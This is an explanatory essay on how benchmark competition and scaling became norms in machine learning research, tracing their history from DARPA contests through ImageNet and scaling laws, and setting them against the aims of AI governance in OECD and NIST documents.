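# Benchmark competition and scale as norms of machine learning research, and their conflict with AI governance

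## What are the norms of optimisation and scale, and what does governance ask for?

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, people build programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. Two norms are widespread in the field. Under the optimisation norm, researchers are expected to show the worth of their work by improving a score on an accepted measure. Under the scale norm, they are expected to make progress through larger models, more data and more computing power. Both norms are in tension with some of what governments and standards bodies want from the people who build AI systems. AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutional practices that societies use to pursue those aims.

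### A contest between two classifiers

Suppose two teams, one in Lagos and one in Lyon, each build a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Each classifier takes a small grey image of a handwritten digit and names the digit. Both teams start from the same 60,000 labelled images, the training set, and adjust their program's internal numbers to reduce a loss, a formula whose value grows as the program's answers get worse. Each team then tests its program on another 10,000 labelled images, the held-out test set, which neither team used for training. The Lagos program gets 98.2% right and the Lyon program 98.5%. A conference publishes the Lyon paper and rejects the Lagos paper.

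The teams are invented, but the task is a real one, known to researchers as MNIST. The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) use it in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* to set out the parts of a benchmark: a problem to learn, a dataset with a fixed split between training and evaluation, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard, which publicly ranks systems by score. The best score so far is called the state of the art. On MNIST it is about 99.87%, and researchers regard the problem as solved. Some benchmarks, including many for language models, have no training set of their own, but systems can still be compared because the task, test data and scoring rule are fixed.

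The loss a team minimises can differ from the measure used to rank programs. A common loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program gives the correct label. If the program gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the loss on that image is about 0.11; at 0.6 it is about 0.51. Both answers count as correct, so accuracy is the same. Teams train on the loss because it changes smoothly as they adjust the program's internal numbers, but they report accuracy because readers understand it.

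To read 98.5% as a fact about the Lyon program, and not just about those 10,000 images, takes some assumptions. Write $f$ for the program, $D_e$ for the test set, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label, and $\ell$ for the error on one image (0 if the answer is right, 1 if it is wrong). The error on the test is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

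while the quantity of interest is the expected error on a fresh image $X$ with label $Y$ from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the average is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test images played no part in building the program, are independent draws from one unchanging source, and are numerous enough. With 10,000 images, the typical chance error in a score near 98.5% is about 0.12 of a percentage point. With 100 images, it would be about 1.2 points, four times the gap between Lyon and Lagos. Weaker conditions can suffice, but if developers keep consulting the test set while they make design choices, they may need a much larger one for the same confidence.

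Even a perfect estimate of $R(f)$ would not show that the Lyon team has advanced image recognition in general. That inference needs further assumptions, for instance that methods which do well on digits also do well on photographs. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, and they use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures.

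The ranking still matters a great deal. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for researchers' practice of justifying a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art. The practice has roots in how American defence funders checked on their grants in the 1980s.

### Two senses of optimisation

Both teams optimised in the mathematical sense, by minimising a loss. That is how people train models, so it would be odd to object to it. The reviewers who preferred the Lyon paper did something different when they took a rise in a number as the sign of worthwhile research.

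In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, Minh Hua, who works at the company Scale AI, and Rita Raley, who works in a university English department, write about the increasingly uniform prose of chatbots (Hua and Raley, 2026). They distinguish mathematical optimisation, which they call unavoidable, from what they call "optimization culture", the assumption that "measurable improvement along predefined axes exhausts the question of value". This culture typically involves scalarization, which means reducing a judgement with many sides to a single number.

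In the digit contest, suppose that most of the Lyon program's errors are on sevens with a crossbar, while the Lagos program's errors are spread evenly over all the digits. A postal service in a country where people cross their sevens would be better off with the Lagos program, but the scores of 98.2 and 98.5 don't show which digits each program gets wrong.

Hua and Raley find the same collapse in the training of chatbots. Human raters rank several answers to a prompt. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those rankings so that it assigns a single number to any answer, and then adjust the chatbot to earn higher numbers. By Hua and Raley's own description, the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so raters who welcome an invented four-horned unicorn in a story and mark down a fabricated citation in a legal brief can train it to score the two differently. Hua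 and Raley therefore go too far when they conclude that the two are indistinguishable to the mathematics of this procedure. The procedure does require somebody to decide beforehand how to trade one quality against another, and the distinction between the two senses of optimisation holds without their stronger claim.

They also quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote of British universities that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This is a familiar wording of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people are rewarded for raising it.

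The optimisation norm is weaker than optimisation culture. A reviewer can think that scores are a poor guide to merit and still ask for a higher score because other reviewers do.

### Scale

A model's scale consists of its parameters, training data and training compute. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The simplest digit classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight for each of the ten digits and adds one constant per digit, which makes 7,850 parameters. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. Data is the quantity of training examples, measured for language models in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A common estimate for language models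 is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Researchers fit formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Some lawmakers have written compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, above which extra duties apply to a model or its developer.

Researchers often scale up their models to get higher scores. The Lagos team might overtake Lyon next year by using the same method with a network ten times the size. But either expectation can exist without the other. If an organiser caps every entrant's compute, entrants still compete for the top score but can't do so by scaling up. A company may also train a larger model because it expects the model to be more useful in general, without aiming for any particular leaderboard.

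### When a practice is a norm

Calling these expectations norms implies that people follow them because of what they expect others to do. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri compares brushing her teeth with asking for a salary in proportion to her education. She would brush her teeth whatever other people did, but she would not ask for that salary if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

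In *The Rules We Live By*, the book's opening chapter, Bicchieri turns the contrast into a definition. A rule for a certain type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know that the rule applies there and prefer to follow it on condition that:

- they believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations); and
- they believe that enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations), perhaps with rewards or penalties attached.

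People who stopped believing these things would stop wanting to conform. They don't have to reason this through, since Bicchieri offers the definition as a reconstruction and thinks much compliance is automatic. A doctoral student who adds a table of rival methods' scores to every draft without thinking about it may still be following a norm.

Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. Choosing a test is such a situation, because each team would like to report results on a test that favours its own program, but if every team does so, nobody can compare the results. Bicchieri's illustrative pay-offs for the prisoner's dilemma fit the case. Two teams get 3 each if both accept a common test and 1 each if both pick tests that favour their own programs. If only one accepts the common test, it gets 0 and its rival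 gets 4. A team that cares only about its own pay-off therefore picks the favourable test whatever its rival does. A team that follows the norm ranks mutual cooperation first and lone cooperation last, so it accepts the common test as long as it expects its rival to do the same. By getting teams to accept a common test, this part of the optimisation norm makes their results comparable.

The scale norm may in places be closer to what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, where people want to do as others do and give up nothing they care about by conforming. A looser definition covers both: a norm is a practice that people follow because they see others follow it and expect approval if they do or a penalty if they don't.

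A method that people use only because it works needs no such support. A laboratory that trains a larger model because larger models make fewer errors does so for a practical reason, like the people who brush their teeth in Bicchieri's example. A norm differs from a useful method in that people follow or enforce it even where it does not help. For example, a paper might explain why small classifiers fail on crossed sevens. A reviewer who demands experiments on a huge model before accepting it, though the explanation does not depend on them, is enforcing the scale norm.

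A researcher may scale up by mistake where it does not help, so a wasted training run is weak evidence of a norm unless there is also evidence of what the researcher thought others expected. Reviews, surveys and interviews provide better evidence of this than counts of papers do. Many practices will turn out to be both useful and enforced. A company that buys more chips to win customers is responding to a market rather than to what researchers expect of one another.

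A norm in this sense can also persist after it stops being popular. If researchers who consider leaderboards overrated don't say so, each sees the others compete and infers that they approve. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and *The Rules We Live By* argues that it can sustain norms that most people dislike. Evidence is needed to establish whether that has happened in machine learning.

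### The aims of governance

Responsible AI governance has six aims that bear on these norms: safety, accountability, fairness, transparency, limited environmental cost, and dispersed power, meaning that control of the technology is not concentrated in a few firms or states. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a convenient official source. It was adopted by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and last revised in May 2024. The Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it commit politically to its principles.

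| Aim | A corresponding demand in the OECD text |
|---|---|
| Safety | As appropriate, have mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour |
| Accountability | Keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that developers can analyse outputs and answer inquiries |
| Fairness | Manage the risk of harmful bias at each phase of a system's life |
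| Transparency | Where feasible and useful, give plain information about the data and logic behind an output, so that the people it affects can understand it |
| Limited environmental cost | Pursue outcomes that protect natural environments |
| Dispersed power | For governments: foster access to data and computing infrastructure, and encourage competition |

These demands differ in how specific they are. Traceability gives the Lyon team a definite task, such as keeping a record of where its training images came from. The environmental clause sets no quantity, so a developer could claim to follow it without ever measuring the electricity used in a training run. The OECD places no direct duty on developers to disperse power. The closest it comes is asking governments to foster ways to share "AI knowledge", which includes data, code and models, and a researcher can contribute by publishing them.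 Officials are still working out the details of transparency. In July 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released draft templates for the documentation that developers make public.

NIST's main text on the subject is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST asks developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and to document how they ran the test. Measurement as such is therefore compatible with governance. For a system that reads handwritten digits on mail, an official following this guidance would ask whether the sevens in the test set look like those on the country's envelopes.

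Governments disagree on some of the aims. In 2024 the OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. A year later the White House, in its AI Action Plan, instructed NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which is now under revision. It is therefore unclear whether the environmental aim and parts of the fairness aim still have official standing in the United States.

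The six aims can conflict, and NIST says that "tradeoffs are usually involved". Developers may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose outputs people can interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. Dispersing power can also conflict with safety. A developer who posts a model's parameters for anyone to download spreads control over the technology but can no longer shut down every copy. In NIST's view, analysis can show that a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at play in the setting, and people should make it openly and be able to justify it. Reviewers who rank systems on a single score have already made that choice, because they give no weight to anything the score leaves out.

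## How did beating a benchmark become the measure of progress?

The expectation that a new method should beat the best earlier score took hold in the 1980s, when an American military agency made it a condition of its grants. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this expectation spread. It draws on interviews with 45 people, including officials who introduced the first contests, and traces the topics of 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues. It divides the history into three periods: symbolic AI from 1956 to 1987, benchmarking from 1987 to 2011, and deep learning from 2012 to 2021, when the study ends.

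Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, scientists review one another's papers and then, over years, cite and adopt some results and ignore others. They weigh many values, such as novelty, simplicity, cost and how much a result explains. In formal evaluation, a central body sets a standard test of one or a few values and gets a quick answer. Most sciences use both. Biologists may argue for a decade over a theory of how a bacterium behaves, but a drug based on that theory has to pass a clinical trial. Koch and Peterson consider AI research unusual because formal evaluation displaced much of the organic kind, even for work that other fields would consider basic science.

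### Grants without tests

From the early 1960s, the agency now called DARPA, which funds research with possible military uses, was the main funder of American AI research. The first head of its computing programme, whose motto was "Fund people, not projects!", gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963. The agency then gave leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon grants of two or three million dollars a year, with few conditions.

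Most of these researchers worked on symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. They disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy looked for it in formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected it to emerge from many simple modules working together. Nobody understood the brain well enough to settle the matter, and computers could handle only toy problems, such as stacking imaginary blocks. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers for signs of nervousness, because the grantees kept a "code of silence" about one another's weaknesses.

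In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules supplied by specialists. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule connecting such diseases to the patient's sex. When the products fell short of their makers' promises, the market and the easy grants disappeared.

Researchers working on handwriting recognition had already begun testing their methods on shared data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman mailed copies to other laboratories for the cost of reproduction and postage. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored only 19.6% on the shared characters. One of those inventors,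 Bledsoe, later trained a program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman thought a proper standard would need far more careful design, but laboratories used these cards because they were available. Koch and Peterson's picture of a field without rigorous evaluation therefore fits the symbolic AI elite better than this smaller group.

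### The common task framework

Speech recognition was especially hard to fund. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had published a letter comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed in 1985 to let researchers compete for it. A colleague, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987. The procedure became known as the common task framework, and for speech it works like this:

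1. The funder chooses a problem of practical use and defines a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. Organisers collect recordings with correct transcripts and give every team the same portion for building its system.
3. A neutral body keeps the remaining recordings back. For DARPA this was NIST, the standards institute that now publishes the AI risk framework.
4. Each team's program transcribes the unseen recordings, and the neutral body scores all of them by one measure, such as the share of words they get right.
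5. The organisers publish the scores. The winner gets the grant, and every team has to share its methods.
6. In the next round, all the teams can build on the best method so far.

Funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress, but researchers gave up a good deal of freedom because DARPA now picked the problems and the measure of success. One researcher complained that it was like "being in first grade again".

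In the 1987 contest, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method that estimates from examples how probable each sequence of sounds and words is. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". The BBN model won narrowly that year and clearly the next, against a larger field. The scoring was crude, since missing the word "not" was penalized no more than missing "the", but it settled a dispute that years of argument had left open.

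### From a funder's rule to a norm

Researchers who enter a contest because they need the grant are responding to an incentive. On Bicchieri's account, they follow a norm only if they also act on what they believe their peers do and expect. There are signs that such a norm developed later. Orr and Kang found that some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA money, and that teams began testing their own systems every hour. The linguist Mark Liberman, who knew many of the participants, called the cycle of training and testing "addictive". His remark is weak evidence of a norm, because people can enjoy watching a score rise whatever their peers do or expect.

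Publication standards are better evidence that researchers themselves had come to judge progress by benchmarks, because reviewers did not award grants. Koch and Peterson found that state-of-the-art results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the major venues, though such results were not enough on their own. By then researchers were running contests without the government, and companies had begun to pay for them.

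The best known of these was the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It released 100 million ratings, kept a private test set and showed progress on a public leaderboard. More than 50,000 people entered. The team that reached the target in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the combination because its engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. The company had also started streaming films, so it could see what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings. The leaderboard had measured accuracy correctly, but it did not account for the engineering work needed to use the winning system or for how useful the predictions would still be to Netflix.

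### ImageNet and the narrowing of the field

Accuracy was already the leading value in the 1990s and 2000s, but it wasn't the only one. Papers often included learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Theorists studied efficiency and simplicity along with error. Several families of methods had similar scores, so researchers could choose among them on other grounds.

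That changed after the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs labelled with the objects in them. The winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths, called parameters, are adjusted during training. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. Its design closely resembled a 1989 network with about 10,000 parameters, but AlexNet's developers trained it on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million. Work on such many-layered networks is called deep learning.

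Koch and Peterson searched the 90,000 papers in their collection for keywords belonging to five approaches and estimated how often new papers on each appeared. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the output of the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, a field with one dominant approach and one standard of success.

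Keyword counts show when the field narrowed but not why, so Koch and Peterson rely on interviews and an argument about careers to explain it. If a paper needs a top score, they argue, the safest plan is to adjust the current best method. A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that large neural networks are hard to interpret, so reviewers found it harder to judge them on anything except their scores. Deep learning, which benchmarks had favoured, therefore made researchers more dependent on benchmarks.

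Researchers dispute how far the 2012 result reflected the merits of neural networks. Koch and Peterson write that other methods could not exploit graphics cards and large datasets to the same extent. The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, thinks that designs easier to explain and cheaper to run could have produced the same jump if somebody had entered one. Money and talent then went to neural networks. If Donoho is right, a contest can commit a field to one method for a decade partly because of who happened to enter.

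*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) offers two hypotheses about what benchmarks do to a research community. The first is that they pacify it. AI has a long record of bitter quarrels, and researchers who accept a common test can rank their methods without agreeing on a theory. The speech contests fit this hypothesis. But benchmarks could not settle whether good scores were enough without a theory to explain them. Researchers argued over this in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht used a prize speech at a leading conference to compare deep learning to alchemy, because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that rejecting such methods for lack of theory was like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

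Campolo's second hypothesis is that benchmarks train researchers to extrapolate. A steady series of records leads them to expect the next one. When scores approach the ceiling, somebody designs a harder test and the series continues. Researchers come to see the future as a continuation of the present, which Campolo considers a conservative outlook for people who work on new technology. The commentary has no interviews or counts of its own to support this, but Koch and Peterson quote an Apple scientist who says the industry keeps adding data and computation because breakthroughs are unpredictable, while with this approach "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

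### The case for competing on shared tests

Donoho attributes machine learning's rapid progress to three practices that its researchers adopted: sharing data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on benchmark challenges with public scores. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves.

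Donoho argues for combining shared data, shared code and competitive challenges by showing what happens when one is missing. Medical researchers who cannot share patient records have no common dataset on which to compare results. Teams in the Netflix Prize did not have to share their code, so rivals could not readily build on it. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge lack a defined task and a score that attracts many researchers. A challenge alone is not sufficient either, because an arbitrary set of tweaks can win a close contest by luck. Other researchers have to inspect the winning method to find out whether it holds up.

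Donoho's evidence for this is mostly his own observation over almost fifty years, along with examples from several sciences. He does not measure how fast comparable fields progress with and without the three practices. He also estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, which could explain much of the same progress. In support of his claim, he reports that challenges had already brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor results to human level with older methods. He does not defend companies that publish scores but keep their data and code secret, and he acknowledges that some large laboratories do not follow the practices he recommends.

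### Why rankings held up when scores did not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still sees a scientific case for them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks mainly provide a ranking of models. A model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking tends to stay the same.

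*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) tested this by collecting new images according to ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy fell, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. When a model was counted as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses, the 13 leading models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points on one of the new test sets, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

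The ImageNot experiment was a harder test. It used a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible, filled with noisy images from the web. The researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. Hardt reports that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the comparison covered six algorithms and that the gains from one to the next were also similar. The sample was small and all six were image classifiers, so the result does not show that rankings carry over to other kinds of task.

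A stable ranking is more useful to a researcher choosing a method than to an official deciding whether to allow a product. The official needs to know how often the product will fail, and absolute error rates do not carry over from the benchmark.

### Why reusing a test set did less harm than expected

Machine learning researchers published their test sets online and reused them for years, although statisticians advise keeping a test set hidden and using it only once. This should have caused overfitting, where a method succeeds by matching accidental features of particular examples and then does worse on new ones.

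Suppose 1,000 teams enter the digit contest, and every program would get exactly 98.5% of fresh images right. If the programs' errors on the 10,000 test images are independent, the luckiest program will score about 98.9% by chance, and its makers will announce a new state of the art although it is no better than the others. Repeated feedback makes the problem worse, because a contestant who changes the answer to one image at a time and watches the score can eventually work out every label without recognising any digits.

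There was much less overfitting than this suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. Entrants could follow a public ranking during each competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

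Researchers have proposed several explanations. Real programs tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 entries offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score. Tasks with many possible labels are also harder to exploit by guessing. A third explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. If a team's choice of program depends on the test data only through one of $M$ possible descriptions, fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every program on the list satisfies

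$$\left|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test examples and, as before, $\hat{R}(f)$ is the error on the test and $R(f)$ the expected error on fresh examples. Because $M$ enters through its logarithm, the list can be very long before the guarantee becomes useless.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the third explanation with AI research agents. Agents have an advantage over human subjects because an experimenter can start a fresh one that remembers nothing. One agent, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, tried up to several hundred ways of training a program and saw how each scored on a validation set, which is a group of examples used to compare attempts. Another agent condensed the strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result using only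 the note and the training data.

Across eight datasets, the first agent set 41 successive records, and the fresh agents matched 38 of them. Without a note, the fresh agents only reached the level of the first agent's first attempt. A result counted as a match if it fell short by no more than 5%, which is a loose standard for accuracy, since 91% would count as matching 95%.

The researchers also replaced the first agent's score with a single bit indicating whether the latest program beat the best so far. The agent did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. With 50 attempts and at most seven records, about 14 million histories could lead to the seventh record. For 5,000 validation examples, the formula still guarantees, with 95% confidence across all seven records, that the last score is within 4.7 points of its true value. The margin for the first record is 2.4 points.

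Bertran and colleagues then tested whether the method could detect overfitting by deliberately causing it. They gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate, untouched data. Fresh agents working from notes of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of those 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

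This is good evidence that ordinary research strategies are compressible. But a short note works because Claude already knows a lot about machine learning, and people learned much of that by competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the eight datasets. Some information from old tests may therefore reach the fresh agent through its training instead of the note. Bertran and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and suggest repeating the work on datasets newer than the model.

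### Why language models are a harder case

The agents in that experiment built programs for fixed tasks from fixed training data. Hardt gives three reasons to expect less stable rankings when benchmarks compare the language models themselves.

First, developers train their models on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it resembles the test. A weaker model may score higher because it trained on more text like the test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

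The second reason is that language models can attempt almost any task, so benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark ranks two models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models are added. They trail both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between them on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders, and that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

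Third, people have fewer and fewer ways to check the work of models that outperform them. Developers can use one model to judge another, but these judges favour their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Meanwhile, people outside research have also begun to follow benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that many highlighted benchmarks play down construct validity and present results as progress towards general intelligence, though they mostly test science and mathematics. It concludes that they work less as standardised measurements than as flexible stories for positioning a product in the market.

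*Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025) compares Donoho's idea of frictionless reproducibility to distributed optimisation, in which many computers search for a better solution in parallel. Thousands of teams try small changes to the best public method, the leaderboard shows which changes raised the score, and everyone continues from there. Engineers call this hill climbing. It works only where a small improvement visibly raises some number. Teams can use a test set to check whether they misread fewer digits, but no test set would show them which proposal is better for deciding who should answer for a misdelivered letter. Researchers who win recognition by raising scores have little reason to take up such goals, however much they matter.

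## Why did larger scale become the expected way to improve?

A team that wants a higher score can look for a better method, or it can run its existing method with more computing power, more data and a larger model. For a long time scaling up was also risky, because nobody could predict with much confidence how much the extra resources would help. Around 2020, researchers working on language models found that they could forecast the improvement, which made spending on scale much easier to justify.

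### Scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next token in web text. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured the same kind of loss as in the digit example and averaged it over all the tokens in a test set.

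"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. This meant that each doubling of one of them cut the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, and ten times the compute, well spent, cut it by about 11%. The network's proportions mattered far less, and the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. A researcher who read this in 2020 had good reason to think that a year spent adjusting those proportions would be wasted and that a larger model would reliably do better. The paper also suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

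"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" said that the trend of lower loss with greater scale would eventually end. Nobody can fully predict the next word of a text, so the loss can't fall to zero. Two of the paper's equations also contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to spend a larger budget turned out to be wrong. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 the largest models had hundreds of billions of parameters, but most had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argue that the advice favoured size too heavily partly because Kaplan and colleagues used one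 training schedule for all their models. This schedule, which developers fix beforehand, sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. A loss taken partway through a run was therefore higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) concluded, from training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, built to test this, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

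### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

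For Chinchilla, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937.$$

This training run took about $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A developer who uses ten times as much compute, and increases model size and training data by the same factor, multiplies each by the square root of ten, or about 3.16.

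| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9\times10^{23}$ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| $5.9\times10^{24}$ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0564 | 0.1182 | 1.865 |
| $5.9\times10^{25}$ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.072, or less than 4%. This means the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, as a geometric average, rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by only another 0.051.

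Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. The same formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher, 0.057 above Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla answered 7.6 percentage points more of the MMLU questions correctly. Dividing the same compute budget more sensibly between model size and training data lowered the predicted loss by nearly four fifths as much as ten times the compute would have.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later disputed the constants. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The rounded constants fitted the data badly, and the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One cause was the rounding. Hoffmann's team confirmed the other, which was that the fitting program had stopped too early because it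 averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The flawed fit also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the team's other two methods supported roughly that number.

With the refitted constants, the best ratio returns to about 20. Chinchilla's predicted loss becomes 1.974, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.921, a gain of 0.053 instead of 0.072. Changing from Gopher's division of the compute budget to Chinchilla's then gives about half the gain of a tenfold increase in compute. The refit therefore reduces the predicted gain from ten times the compute by about a quarter, but does not change the general shape of the curve.

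### Why people pay for a small gain they can predict

Developers usually know their budget before they start, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they can typically train their largest model only once. A scaling law lets them make their mistakes on small models first. They train a few dozen of these, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well the large model should perform.

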